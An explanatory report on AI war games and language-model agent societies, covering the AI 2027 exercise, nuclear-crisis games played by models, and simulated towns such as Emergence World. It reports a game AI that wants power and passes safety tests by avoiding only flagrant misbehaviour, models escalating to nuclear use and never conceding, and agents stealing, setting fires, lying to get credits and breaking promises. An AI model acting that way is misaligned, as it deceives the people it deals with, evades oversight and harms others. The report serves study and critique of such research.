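The AI Futures Project's exercise takes four hours and works for 8 to 14 people, according to the project's *About Us* page. It begins in April 2027 of the AI 2027 scenario, when an American company has just built an AI that programs better than any human and China has stolen a copy. The organisers start there because they think the story becomes much harder to predict afterwards. By the time they wrote the page, they had run the exercise more than 30 times, with participants including researchers from leading AI companies, congressional staff and journalists.

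Most runs of the AI 2027 exercise end with superintelligence, which does what people intended in some runs but not in others. Every run includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few include a world war. These results can't independently confirm the AI 2027 scenario, because the project used more than a dozen earlier exercises to write it, and the current exercise starts from that scenario.

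One participant's account of two sessions shows how much a single assumption can matter. In the first session, the organisers asked everyone to assume that the American government was much more worried about AI, and more competent, than they really expected. The American government led an international agreement to pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, the organisers made China the worried and competent government instead, the other players behaved roughly as expected, and the AIs won easily.

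The participant thought the difference came from bargaining power. If talks failed, the United States could still expect to win the race, so China was willing to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the benefits. When China wanted the pause, it had little to offer an American government that was ahead and unconcerned. The leader's attitude matters most here, as it does in the race model in which a leader who fears a catastrophe enough pauses whatever its rival does.

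The explanation is more useful than the two results. Each version was played only once, and one organiser thought bolder play by China might have changed the ending. The second session also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time to negotiate. The AIs' victory depended on how persuasive they were, and the participant doubted that real AIs would be as persuasive.

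The second session also raised a problem with safety tests. The AI in this game wanted power but had some ethical limits. The American companies tested mainly for flagrant misbehaviour, which the AI would have avoided anyway, so they didn't discover that it wanted power. This doesn't show that real tests would fail, but anyone who designs them can check for the same gap.

### Are a few games enough?

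A small number of runs is better for finding ideas than for estimating how common they are, because an idea, like the warning about the phone networks, needs to come up only once to be useful. If one group in five would think of an option, the chance that four groups all miss it is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. With ten groups, the chance falls to 11 per cent.

Frequencies are much harder to establish. The public's reaction came up in two of the four Robot Insurgency sessions. Even if these had been a random sample of all possible groups, the true share of groups that would discuss it could be anywhere from about 7 to 93 per cent. In practice, groups aren't chosen at random, because organisers recruit through their own contacts and among people already interested in AI.

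Smith and colleagues reply that games are useful precisely when nobody yet knows which factors matter or how they are related. They kept the exercise short so they could repeat it with many kinds of people. Rich Girven, also of RAND, says the purpose is to prepare, not to predict. According to RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI*, researchers there have run hundreds of these exercises.

This is a good answer to the complaint about numbers, as long as nobody uses the games to estimate how likely a war is. It is less convincing on the complaint about rulings. In RAND's exercises, the second stage of the crisis is written in advance, so the facilitator doesn't have to decide whether the participants' first recommendations worked, but the exercise can't test those recommendations either. Smith and colleagues propose giving future players some of the tools that earlier ones asked for, to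 see whether they help, but someone would then have to decide how well each tool works against an AI that doesn't exist.

Smith and colleagues didn't test whether experts would have found the same weaknesses just by reading the scenario. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) explain why war game designers expect a game to reveal more than reading would. Players bring professional habits and unstated beliefs that may never come up in an interview, and they have to make decisions that have consequences in the game. The discussion afterwards can show why they chose as they did. Researchers who study nuclear war have relied on games partly because no two countries have ever used nuclear weapons against each other.

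### Language models as players

Researchers can run many more games when language models replace the human players. In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), they found that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, reacted strongly to how the scenario was framed, and couldn't represent meaningful differences between opponents.

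Payne, who studies strategy at King's College London, had newer models play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games with a total of 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played itself once. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced its intended action, and then chose its actual one. It had 30 options, which Payne scored from -95 for complete surrender to 1000 for all-out nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the options but not the scores. Each choice had a small chance of being replaced by a more aggressive one, to simulate an accident.

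| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Won without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| Won with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The win counts exclude games that models played against themselves, but the percentages include them. Panda and Reddie report that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering in any of the 21 games. The mildest option they chose was returning to the starting position, which they did 45 times, or about 7 per cent of the time.

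Of the models tested, GPT-5.2 changed the most when there was a deadline. It reached tactical nuclear use in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, from King's College London, points out that testing a model in a single scenario may therefore not be enough. But the games with deadlines also had different stories, so it's unclear how much of the change was due to the deadline. Playing each story with and without a deadline would answer that question.

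The last row of the table is misleading unless the reader knows about the accident rule. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war in two games, more than any other model, but never chose it. It chose moves ranked at 725 and 950, and accidents raised both to 1000. Gemini made the only deliberate choice of all-out war, by the fourth turn of a scenario about fear of a first strike. A rule written into the program can affect the results as much as a facilitator's ruling, but anyone can read the rule and rerun the games without it.

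Payne also interprets one of GPT-5.2's attacks as using its reputation for restraint to surprise Gemini. GPT-5.2 held back for 18 turns, then launched a large nuclear campaign when Gemini had predicted a conventional attack. But on that final turn, GPT-5.2 announced the same level of attack that it chose. It may have planned the surprise, or it may have just responded to its last chance to avoid losing.

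Payne suggests that training may make it easier for models to escalate than to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. Panda and Reddie think the text the models were trained on is a plausible cause. The classic books on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and much less has been written about how to end a war or accept defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on being believed. No one has tested either explanation by training models on different material and having them play the same games.

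Panda and Reddie call it a "category error" to treat games between models as war games, because war games are for studying human judgement. Payne's results are evidence about language models, which is useful if governments are going to take advice from these models, but they aren't evidence of what a president would do. Payne is more hopeful about using models to study strategy, provided researchers first check them against known patterns of human reasoning.

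Panda and Reddie would rather use models to help run games between people. A model could draft scenarios, prepare answers to questions players are likely to ask, and search the transcripts for patterns that a person could check. With transcripts of all 43 games of Intelligence Rising, the facilitators could have counted how often the losing side attacked.

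## What have language-model agents done in invented societies?

The models in Payne's nuclear games faced one opponent at a time and chose from a fixed list of moves. In a language-model society, many agents share a world that keeps running, where they can talk, trade, make friends and sometimes commit crimes. A language model only produces text in response to text and retains nothing from one request to the next, so a surrounding program has to supply the agents' memory and the shared world.

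### How an agent takes a turn

Most of these societies adapt a design from *Generative Agents* (2023), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues at Stanford and Google. They put 25 agents in Smallville, a town that looked like a simple video game, and ran it for two simulated days. One agent, Isabella Rodriguez, ran a café, and the researchers gave her the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party there. If a customer walks in, Isabella's turn goes roughly like this:

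1. Observation: the town's program describes what is near Isabella in plain sentences, such as "a customer is ordering coffee", and adds them to her memory.
2. Memory: there are soon too many sentences to show the model at once, so the program scores each one for how recent, how important and how relevant it is, and picks those with the highest totals.
3. Reflection: a few times a day, when enough important things have happened, the program asks the model what general conclusions follow from recent memories. It stores the answers as new memories.
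4. Plan: the model has already written a schedule for Isabella's day. The program now asks whether she should continue with it or react to the customer.
5. Action: the model writes that Isabella invites the customer to her party.
6. Result: the town's program starts a conversation between the two agents. The invitation becomes an observation for the customer, who may remember it later.

The scores in the second step largely determine what an agent seems to care about. If each score runs from 0 to 1, Isabella's plan for the party might get 0.7 for recency, 0.8 for importance and 0.9 for relevance, a total of 2.4. Wiping a table a minute ago might get 1.0, 0.1 and 0.1, a total of 1.2. The model is given the party plan but not the table-wiping, so it writes about the party.

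By the end of the second day, 13 agents knew about the party, and five of the 12 Isabella had invited came. The researchers had given her the wish to hold it, but the agents spread the news and went to the café on their own.

What an agent can do depends as much on the program that carries out its actions as on the model. Smallville's program didn't enforce every rule that people take for granted, so some agents walked into shops after closing time. Others entered an occupied one-person bathroom, apparently assuming that a dormitory bathroom has room for several people.

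In Concordia, a software library that Alexander Vezhnevets and colleagues published later in 2023, another language model decides what happens when an agent acts. They call this model the game master, after the referee in tabletop role-playing games. An agent can attempt anything it can describe, including things no programmer thought of, but the game master may judge the same attempt differently on different occasions. Designers can use ordinary code to track things like money, so that the game master can't let an agent spend coins it doesn't have.

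Other designers leave the results entirely to written rules. *AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an online society of tens of thousands of agents that need food, energy, education and materials. Before an agent acts, part of its program tests the planned steps against the rules and repairs any that would fail. The world can still change after this check, for example if another agent's purchase raises the price of something the first agent needs.

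Project Sid (2024), by the company Altera, put agents into the video game Minecraft, where they could gather materials and build. In a village of 30 agents, they took up different jobs, such as farming, mining and standing guard, although nobody had assigned these jobs. When Altera removed the component that tracked what other agents seemed to want and feel, the agents no longer settled into distinct, lasting roles. The division of labour therefore depended on a component the developers had added, and probably also on training text, which describes many villages with farmers and guards.

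### Five towns with ten residents each

Project Sid's agents ran for about four hours. The startup Emergence AI wanted to see what would happen over weeks. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five copies of one town, each with ten agents, which the company ran for 15 days in March and April 2026. Four of the towns each used a single model for all their agents, and the fifth used a mixture of models. Every town had the same ten jobs, starting conditions, and real-world weather and news.

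An agent in these towns dies if its energy reaches zero, and recharging costs credits. Each agent starts with three credits. It can earn more by describing its achievements to the others, who vote on who deserves a grant. It can also beg or steal. At the town hall, agents can propose laws or the removal of a resident, and a proposal takes effect if 70 per cent agree.

The agents have more than 120 tools, most of them harmless, such as those for writing a diary or posting a notice. The theft tool takes all of a nearby agent's credits, up to ten, and sends the thief home, but the victim and any neighbours know who did it. The arson tool sets a building on fire for four hours and forces everyone out. A third tool lets one agent punch another. The use of any of these three tools is described as illegal in the tool's description.

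The table gives the results of the one run the company published for each town. Crimes are successful punches, thefts and arsons. The last column counts lies that Akkil and colleagues confirmed from the town's records.

| Model running the agents | Alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 |
| Mixture of all four | 3 | 352 | 12 |
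| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The crime totals come from *Emergence World*, Emergence AI's May 2026 post announcing the results, and the press repeated them correctly. Fortune (2026), for example, reported no crime in Claude's town and 183 crimes in Grok's. The total of 352 for the mixed town is less certain, because Akkil and colleagues get 237 when they list its crimes agent by agent. They also give the number of fires set by Flora, the worst offender, as 28 in one place and 56 in another.

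Gemini's and Grok's towns both averaged about 46 crimes a day. Gemini's total was almost four times as high because Grok's town lasted only about four days. Crimes also made up a similar share of everything the agents did, at 5.3 per cent for Gemini and 4.6 per cent for Grok. GPT-5-mini's agents committed hardly any crimes, but they did little else either. They never cast a vote, failed to do what they needed to survive, and were all dead within seven days.

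The agents' instructions partly encouraged the crimes. Every agent was told that it needed influence and could gain some by punching or intimidating others, then immediately warned that violence is criminal. The conflict mediator was told to "manufacture productive conflict", with physical confrontation as one suggested method. The arson tool's description restricted its use to agents whose character was "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". An agent that threw a punch may have been following one instruction and ignoring another.

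Every town had the same instructions, so the instructions can't explain why Claude's agents never used the criminal tools and Gemini's used them hundreds of times. But the totals measure how each model behaves in a role-play that offers crime as an option. They are a poor guide to how often a model would steal if a company gave it access to a bank account.

Claude's town also had the most confirmed lies, with 18. Typically, an agent told its neighbours that it had no credits and was about to shut down, and asked each of them for one credit, although it still had some according to the records. The count excludes 11 false statements that agents made in their own experiments on how lies spread. Akkil and colleagues found these cases by having another language model read all 70,489 recorded actions and then checking what it flagged. Many of its flags in other towns were wrong. For example, it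 marked an agent's complaint about a theft and a fire as a fabrication, although both had happened.

Claude's agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, and 98 per cent of the votes were in favour. Emergence AI describes this as rubber-stamping. But a proposal passed automatically once six agents besides its proposer had voted for it, so up to three opponents might never have voted. The average of 5.7 votes per proposal suggests that voting usually stopped at about that point. The agents may still have been too agreeable, but this rule makes them look more agreeable than they were.

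### Did bad company corrupt the good agents?

In the mixed town, agents running on Claude committed crimes, although they had committed none in their own town. Emergence AI's boldest claim is its conclusion from this that a safe agent can learn unsafe behaviour from others, and that safety is a property of the whole population and not just of the model.

One Claude agent, Kade, the town's risk researcher, committed these crimes. After Flora burned down Kade's home twice, Kade threatened Flora once and robbed Flora twice. These were three actions out of 4,122, and the town's other Claude agent didn't threaten or rob anyone. Kade may have learned this behaviour from its neighbours, but it may also have been retaliating. Nobody burned down Kade's home in Claude's town, so we don't know how it would have responded to that there.

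The evidence that neighbours affect an agent's behaviour is stronger for Grok. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6 per cent of their actions in the all-Grok town and 0.4 per cent in the mixed town. In the all-Grok town, the violence began when one agent punched another and the victim hit back at once. Such chains of retaliation should be shorter when most of the neighbours don't hit back. But the mixed town had only three Grok agents, in three of the ten jobs, so part of the difference may come from the jobs. Running the mixed town again with the models in different jobs would help to separate the effect of the jobs from that of the neighbours.

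Crime in the mixed town rose quickly, then levelled off when seven of the ten agents had died. Akkil and colleagues also suggest that the town may have developed some restraint. But two agents running on Gemini had committed 91 per cent of the crimes in the agent-by-agent count, so crime could have levelled off without any agent becoming more restrained.

The company says it ran each town several times and got the same broad outcomes, although the numbers varied. None of the four models was its maker's best. The company chose cheaper versions because ten agents running for 15 days make many requests. GPT-5-mini, from August 2025, was already well behind the best models when the towns ran, and newer models have since replaced the others too. The results are therefore weak evidence about the strongest models, especially on survival, where GPT-5-mini's agents failed but two other towns had no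 deaths.

### Will agents trade if nobody tells them to?

Emergence AI gave its agents jobs, a constitution and a system of grants. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) gave theirs much less, to see whether loans, gifts and political deals would appear anyway. Each world has six identical agents, run by GPT or DeepSeek models, and lasts up to 25 days. An agent starts with 38 units of energy, uses 3 a day plus 0.08 for every call to its model, and drops out when it has none left. Three cybersecurity puzzles appear each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units, and only the agent assigned to a puzzle can solve it.

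In 12 such worlds, the agents transferred energy to each other 86 times. Before 34 of those transfers, the recipient had too little energy to cover the next day's charge, and 32 of the 34 gave it enough. In a separate world without puzzles, six agents sent 83 messages and transferred nothing. Zhang and Shang conclude that communication, elections and a way to make payments weren't enough to produce trade without productive work.

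This comparison is weaker than it looks because it includes only one world without work. The agents there still had energy when they died from running out of permitted model calls, so a gift of energy couldn't have saved them. In four other worlds, Zhang and Shang kept the puzzles but made energy purely symbolic, so no agent could die from lack of it. The agents in those worlds made one transfer, compared with 41 in matching worlds where energy mattered. Perhaps agents give energy away when it keeps another agent running, whether or not there is work to do.

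The clearest result came from varying the leader's power. The agents in all 12 worlds elected a leader, but the leader assigned the puzzles in only six. In the others, the program assigned them at random. Inequality in work and energy was higher where the leader assigned the puzzles, by 0.085 on a scale from 0 to 1, which only just met the standard of evidence that Zhang and Shang had set in advance. These leaders gave themselves more of the work, but they also left fewer days unassigned, and the longest period any agent went without work was a day and a half shorter on average.

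Some candidates offered favors in exchange for support. One promised another agent a puzzle in return for its vote, won, and gave the puzzles to three others. It later admitted, "I made you a promise and I broke it". Zhang and Shang checked such deals against the records of votes and assignments, because the messages alone were misleading. A text search had found 169 possible promises, but many were only requests or hypothetical offers, and the final count was 54.

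These economies were also failing. The agents in the 12 worlds solved 62 of a possible 900 puzzles and earned 944 units of energy. They used about 1,468 units on the 18,349 model calls that let them think and talk, so they were losing energy even before the daily charge. The gifts and loans are evidence of how agents behave when they are running out of resources, and a prosperous society might behave differently.

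Nobody told these agents to lend or to campaign, but their models were trained on text that describes both. This matters only if the agents are meant as substitutes for people, who first traded without having read about it. It doesn't matter if they are meant to represent future AI agents, which will probably be trained on the same material.

### The town where money stopped moving

Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun (2026), in *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?*, built a larger economy modeled on Lakeside, a district of Pokhara in Nepal. It has 100 agents and 762 businesses, and the program accounts for every payment. The agents work shifts and buy food, and some own businesses, where they can set prices and pay wages. Tourists bring in new money. Most of the 91 runs covered two simulated weeks.

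In the busiest runs, tourists arrived 12 times as often as in the quietest, and businesses took in 4.62 times as much money. Regmi and colleagues used the program's sales records to split this increase into two factors: about 1.50 times as many businesses sold something, and each of those took in about 3.07 times as much. Total wages rose by only 3 per cent, which could have been chance, although in an ordinary economy we would expect some of the extra money to reach the staff. Owners changed about 0.3 per cent of their prices. Wages fell from 90 per cent of revenue in the quietest runs to 20 per cent in the busiest.

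Regmi and colleagues then gave 5,000 rupees directly to each of 20 agents, chosen at random from the 100. About 13 simulated days later, these agents still held 96.7 per cent of the money. They had spent about 200 rupees more than the other agents, or 4 per cent of the grant, and this difference could also have been due to chance. Regmi and colleagues compare this spending with estimates that people spend 20 to 50 per cent of a windfall.

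Part of the explanation is that the agents rarely used their tools to set prices. They did so in only about 18 of the roughly 28,000 tool calls in a typical run. But the designers had also made the menu prices sticky, and Regmi and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated the two causes. They suggest reminding owners that they can raise wages when business is good, which nobody has tried yet. If wages then rose, the main problem would have been that the agents weren't considering that option.

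The comparison with people also seems unfair to the agents. Food is the only purchase the paper lists among their tools, and an agent with 5,000 extra rupees has little reason to eat more, while people can spend a windfall on a fridge or a holiday. Some of the best-known human estimates also cover three months rather than two weeks.

Another problem was unrelated to the agents' preferences. Under the main model, 97 per cent of invitations to talk failed, usually because the platform limited how many conversations an agent could be in. The agents kept sending invitations even though the error message gave the reason, and in one run they received that message 3,894 times. A researcher who looked only at the low number of conversations might have concluded that the agents were unsociable.

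When Regmi and colleagues replaced the model with another, every outcome they measured changed. Median wealth, for example, fell by 23 per cent. Removing the agents' memory tools had no detectable effect on the economy, which is surprising given that much of the design of *Generative Agents* is about memory. However, this test had only six pairs of runs, so it could have missed a moderate effect. Memory may also matter less for simple purchases, such as lunch, than for social tasks, such as organising a party.

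The length of the run also affected the results. After two weeks, the order of the agents from richest to poorest had barely changed, with a correlation of 0.96 between the first and last rankings. The correlation was 0.83 in four runs of 12 weeks and 0.75 in a single run of 26 weeks. Researchers who stopped after two weeks, as most do in such studies, would have concluded that the town's richest agents stay rich.

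### Agents among people

Agents also meet outside these closed worlds, on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Agents post and comment there, and people are only supposed to watch. Within days the agents had invented a mock religion and were discussing their owners at length, and many observers thought they were seeing a society form by itself.

Every agent on Moltbook has an owner, who can write its personality and tell it what to post. In February, the security company Wiz reported that about 17,000 people were behind the site's roughly 1.5 million registered agents. Wiz also found that the site had no way to check whether a post came from an agent or from a person pretending to be one. A striking post is therefore weak evidence of what agents do when left alone. Moltbook is better evidence of what happens when thousands of people send agents with different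 instructions to the same place, and many agents are likely to meet this way in future.

Edge Esmeralda (2026) was a temporary village in Healdsburg, California, where people took part in the experiment alongside agents. Its organisers expected more than 500 residents between 30 May and 27 June, about 150 at a time, and offered each a personal agent. They wanted to know whether such agents could help a real community discuss things, coordinate and govern itself. Cosmos Institute, one of the two organisations that ran the experiment, calls it a "real-world test" in *We Gave a Village Personal AI Agents. Here's What Happened*.

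Unlike the simulated towns, the village can test how real people respond to agents. If an agent arranges a dinner, the guests may decline or be annoyed. But it is harder to tell what the agents contributed. If the residents make a good decision, it may be because of the agents, because of instructions from the agents' owners, or because people who apply to spend a month in a village of technologists and artists are good at organising themselves. To separate these, the organisers would need a similar group without agents, or would have to switch the agents off for some randomly chosen decisions.

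Fan and colleagues recorded human influence in their online society, where users can give their agents long-term goals or short commands. Agents' descriptions of themselves changed more when their users intervened more. But this doesn't prove the users caused the change, because users may intervene when something interesting is already happening to their agent.

Closed worlds contain human influence too. Isabella wanted a party because Park and colleagues wrote that she did, and the conflict mediator in Emergence World looked for fights because that was part of its job description. Researchers can remove such instructions from the prompts and run a closed world again, as they could with the accident rule in Payne's games, but nobody can do this with Moltbook.

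### Economies with a wall around them

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose a "sandbox economy", a set of linked markets where AI agents trade with each other, as something between a closed town and the open internet. Someone may design such an economy, or it may emerge without a plan. It is more or less permeable depending on how much it and the human economy can affect each other. They expect a large, permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless something changes.

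They worry most that problems inside the agents' economy would spread beyond it. In 2010, automated trading programs are thought to have caused a "flash crash", in which share prices collapsed faster than people could react. AI agents that negotiate with each other thousands of times a second could cause similar crashes in other markets. If the agents traded in ordinary money, people outside their economy could lose money.

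One way to insulate the agents would be to give them their own currency. Suppose two people's assistants want the same hotel room for the same night. One assistant could give up the room in return for agent currency from the other, then spend it later on something its user cares about more. Agents could exchange the currency for ordinary money only under certain rules, perhaps with human oversight, so a collapse in its value would do less damage outside the agents' economy.

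Insulation would also make it safer to try out institutions. Tomašev and colleagues discuss auctions that divide resources fairly, ways for an agent to prove who it acts for, and "mission economies", whose markets reward agents for working towards a public goal. Some of these may fail in ways that are hard to predict. For example, early studies have found that more capable assistants negotiate better deals for their users, so an auction designed to be fair might mostly benefit whoever can afford the best assistant. It would be better to discover this in a market where the losses are small. In high-risk sectors, regulators could require agents to pass through a sealed economy before they enter an open one.

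A wall around an agent economy would be difficult to maintain because it depends on the choices of many companies and users, none of which controls it alone. If most companies kept their agents inside, any one of them might profit by letting its own trade outside.

Tomašev and colleagues point out that a completely sealed economy would also be useless, because the agents have to provide something that people want. It might also give misleading results. Zhang and Shang's agents almost stopped helping each other when they no longer needed energy to keep running, but they went on competing for work. Agents that trade in a currency with no outside value might change similarly. An institution that worked in a sealed market would therefore need another trial with small amounts of real money before anyone relied on it.

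## Which findings from language-model societies survive a change of set-up?

When Regmi and colleagues replaced the language model behind their simulated town, every outcome they measured changed. Few researchers find out whether their own results would change like this, because they usually check instead whether the agents seem human.

### What researchers usually check

*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed 35 papers that used interacting language-model agents to represent people. In 22 of them, the main evidence that the simulation resembled reality was subjective, and 15 of those had no other kind. The researchers who ran these simulations asked people, or sometimes another language model, whether the agents were believable, or they pointed out that the simulation showed a familiar pattern such as conformity. Most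 papers relied on a single run, and none thoroughly tested which settings affected the results.

A believable agent is weak evidence because untrained people are bad at telling a model's writing from a person's. Believability may also be the wrong thing to test. Larooij and Törnberg borrow a standard from older simulation research, operational validity, which requires a model to be accurate enough for its intended purpose. Suppose researchers simulate a social network to find out whether a new ranking algorithm would make users angrier with each other. The answer depends on who replies to whom, how quickly, and what the algorithm then shows everyone else. If the agents wrote realistic posts but replied to ten times as many as real users do, the simulation would pass a check of whether its posts read like real ones and still give the wrong answer.

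In *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, Li and Tao (2026) add that much of what people do depends on their surroundings and not on what others say to them. The same population can behave very differently under another voting rule or moderation policy. If a simulation consists only of agents sending each other messages, a researcher can test such a rule or policy only by describing it in a prompt, and so learns how agents respond to the description.

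Comparing the whole society with real data is better, but it can still miss errors. In *Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure*, Aiello (2026) based simulated people on respondents to a national American survey, who had reported how much contact they had with supporters of each party. Language models then decided who would be connected to whom. Some of the networks had a plausible overall structure but gave individuals the wrong mix of contacts. Some models separated Democrats from Republicans more than the survey data showed, while others mainly gave people too little contact with Republicans. Two networks could be about equally divided by party and still surround the same person with a different mix of people. This matters in simulations of persuasion, because people are persuaded by those around them.

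### Could the agents tell what the study was about?

*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) reports a much larger audit, which its latest version extends to 576 studies from 350 papers published up to May 2026. The name stands for six requirements that a simulation should meet before researchers draw conclusions about human groups from it. The percentages exclude studies that reported too little to be judged.

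| Principle | Requirement | Studies that met it |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Agents have different characters or backgrounds | 85.4% |
| Interaction | Agents respond to each other, not to figures supplied by the researcher | 92.6% |
| Memory | Agents carry what has happened into later rounds | 83.5% |
| Minimal control | The instructions don't push agents towards the expected result | 46.7% |
| Unawareness | Agents can't tell what the study is testing | 37.7% |
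| Realism | Researchers compare the result with data about people, not only with another model | 36.1% |

Only 14 of the 576 studies clearly met all six criteria. To test unawareness, the auditors gave six recent language models the studies' instructions and asked what each experiment was about. The models answered correctly in 65.2 per cent of cases. They did best on strategic games such as the prisoner's dilemma, recognising about 84 per cent, probably because textbooks often describe these games.

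In an earlier pilot, older models had recognised only 50.8 per cent, and the auditors conclude that the problem gets worse as models improve. This is plausible, but the pilot covered only 39 of the papers, so some of the increase may come from the choice of studies. A model that can name an experiment when asked may also never think about it while taking part. The 65.2 per cent measures how often recognition could have affected a study, and only a rerun can show whether it did.

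The auditors also asked the six models whether each study's instructions steered the agents unnecessarily. On average, the models flagged 50.6 per cent of the instructions. This figure is less reliable because GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 72 per cent and Gemini 3.7 Flash only 27 per cent. The models' average agreement with human judges on 33 of the same simulations was 0.49, where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. The models often counted a description of an agent's personality as steering, whereas the human judges accepted that a varied population needs such descriptions.

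### Five experiments run again

The auditors then reran five published experiments with the faults removed. They chose experiments that had public code and broke at least one of the rules on steering and awareness. The reruns can therefore show that these faults can produce a result, but not how often they do across the field.

In one experiment, a false news story spread through a group of agents instructed to show confirmation bias, the tendency to believe whatever fits one's existing views. When the auditors deleted that instruction, the share of agents who believed the story fell from 56 to 33 per cent. To check whether just changing the wording could explain the drop, they repeated the test with paraphrased prompts, and the gap shrank from 23 to 16 points.

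Another experiment tested the psychologist Fritz Heider's theory that relationships among three people tend towards balance, so that my friend's enemy becomes my enemy too. In the original version, agents read a list of who liked whom and then updated their own relationships, and 61 per cent of the trios ended up balanced. In the rerun, agents had to work out the relationships from conversation, and only 34 per cent of the trios ended up balanced. An agent whose two friends were enemies typically remarked on the problem and stayed friends with both.

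The auditors had changed several things at once in this rerun, so they also tested the changes separately. Letting the agents talk made almost no difference. Giving them distinct characters lowered the share of balanced trios by 14 points, and hiding the purpose of the study lowered it by 26. Some of the original agents had mentioned Heider's theory while deciding whom to like. This is good evidence that an experiment's result can change when the agents recognise the experiment, at least when the theory is famous and the instructions practically state it.

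The remaining three experiments had mixed results:

- **The telephone game.** A message passed along a chain of 15 agents, who had been told to repeat it as accurately as possible. Without that instruction, its meaning drifted faster, at a rate that the auditors couldn't statistically distinguish from that of agents told to be inaccurate.
- **Following the crowd.** The original agents read how many others had chosen each answer. When they had to learn this from a discussion, they followed the majority less, and in some versions not at all.
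- **Making friends.** In the original, a few agents became far more popular than the rest when newcomers could see how many friends everyone had. The same pattern appeared when agents chose friends by talking to them, although the rerun had 300 agents and the original 2,500.

*The PIMMUR Principles* describes the published effects as often vanishing or reversing. For most of these five, "weakening" would be more accurate, since a third of the agents still believed the false story. The network result survived, and we can trust it more because the agents were no longer given the numbers.

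### The same words in a different layout

Researchers can also test a finding by changing something that shouldn't affect it. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) did this with a ten-round prisoner's dilemma in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*. They described the agents as strategic and aiming to maximise their own payoff, and wrote this description as a paragraph, a bulleted list and a table without changing its meaning. With GPT-5.2, the rate of cooperation differed by 76 percentage points between two of the layouts, while the same change made a difference of 1 point with another model.

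Ye and colleagues ran each version 30 times with different random seeds. A researcher who had used only one of the layouts could have done the same, got similar results every time, and concluded that the finding was reliable. Repeating a run with the same prompt shows how much the result depends on chance, but researchers have to rewrite the prompt to find out how much the result depends on it.

Nobody can test every wording, so Ye and colleagues suggest matching the amount of testing to the claim. Someone using a simulation to look for ideas should at least show that the result doesn't depend on a single prompt, seed or model. Someone claiming to explain why a simulated society became polarised should also vary the agents' descriptions, their memories, how they interact and how polarisation is measured. Advice to a government or a company needs the most testing. By this standard, researchers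 who ran a simulated town with only one set of instructions can use it to suggest what to look for in other towns, but not to explain why its residents turned to crime.

A result could pass all these tests and still have the wrong explanation. *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling* (Zhao, Pham and Vincent, 2026) repeats an example from the philosopher Carl Craver. Two sticks marked with logarithmic scales can multiply numbers quite reliably, but most people don't multiply that way, so the sticks don't explain how people do it. Similarly, language-model agents may spread a rumour because they respond to each other as people would, or because they have read many stories in which rumours spread. The two societies would look alike until someone changed the conditions. The difference matters to researchers who want to know what a new rule against rumours would do.

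Zhao and colleagues therefore propose a four-level scale that separates how well a simulation reproduces a pattern from how plausible its account of the cause is. To get above the lowest level, modellers have to say which parts of the simulation correspond to which parts of the real process, which is difficult when the agents are as opaque as language models. Modellers can still learn something about causes without looking inside the model by removing one component at a time, as the auditors did with Heider's theory.

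Results may also vary with the program that runs the simulated world, which researchers increasingly ask a language model to write. *ABSClaw* (He, Gao and colleagues, 2026) limits the model to 26 standard operations, such as sending a message or transferring a resource, and takes the people, places and social ties from surveys, maps and real networks. When five models built simulations for 193 tasks, this method reduced the gap between the best and worst model from 67 to 26 points out of 200. The scores, which are partly based on another language model's judgement, measure how well the programs ran and carried out the request. They don't measure whether the simulated societies came to the same conclusions. There are also no surveys or maps to use for a society that doesn't exist yet.

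### How many cases are ten agents?

A simulation with a thousand agents seems to provide a thousand observations. This would be true if the agents were independent. Suppose that researchers measure something in *n* agents, such as how much each one gives away, and take the average. If the measurements are independent and each has variance *v*, the variance of the average is *v*/*n*. If every pair of agents has a correlation of *c*, the variance is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* - 1)*c*. The average is then only as precise as one from a smaller number of independent agents, which is

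*n* / (1 + (*n* - 1)*c*)

Ten agents with a correlation of 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent agents. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1 divided by the correlation. A thousand agents count as about 2 at a correlation of 0.5 and about 10 at a correlation of 0.1.

Agents in these societies may be correlated because they run on the same model and because they talk to each other. Sharing a model is a problem if the claim is about people or AI systems in general, but not if it is only about that model, since copies that never interact are separate samples of its behaviour. Talking is a problem for either kind of claim, because one agent's chance remark can influence everyone who hears about it.

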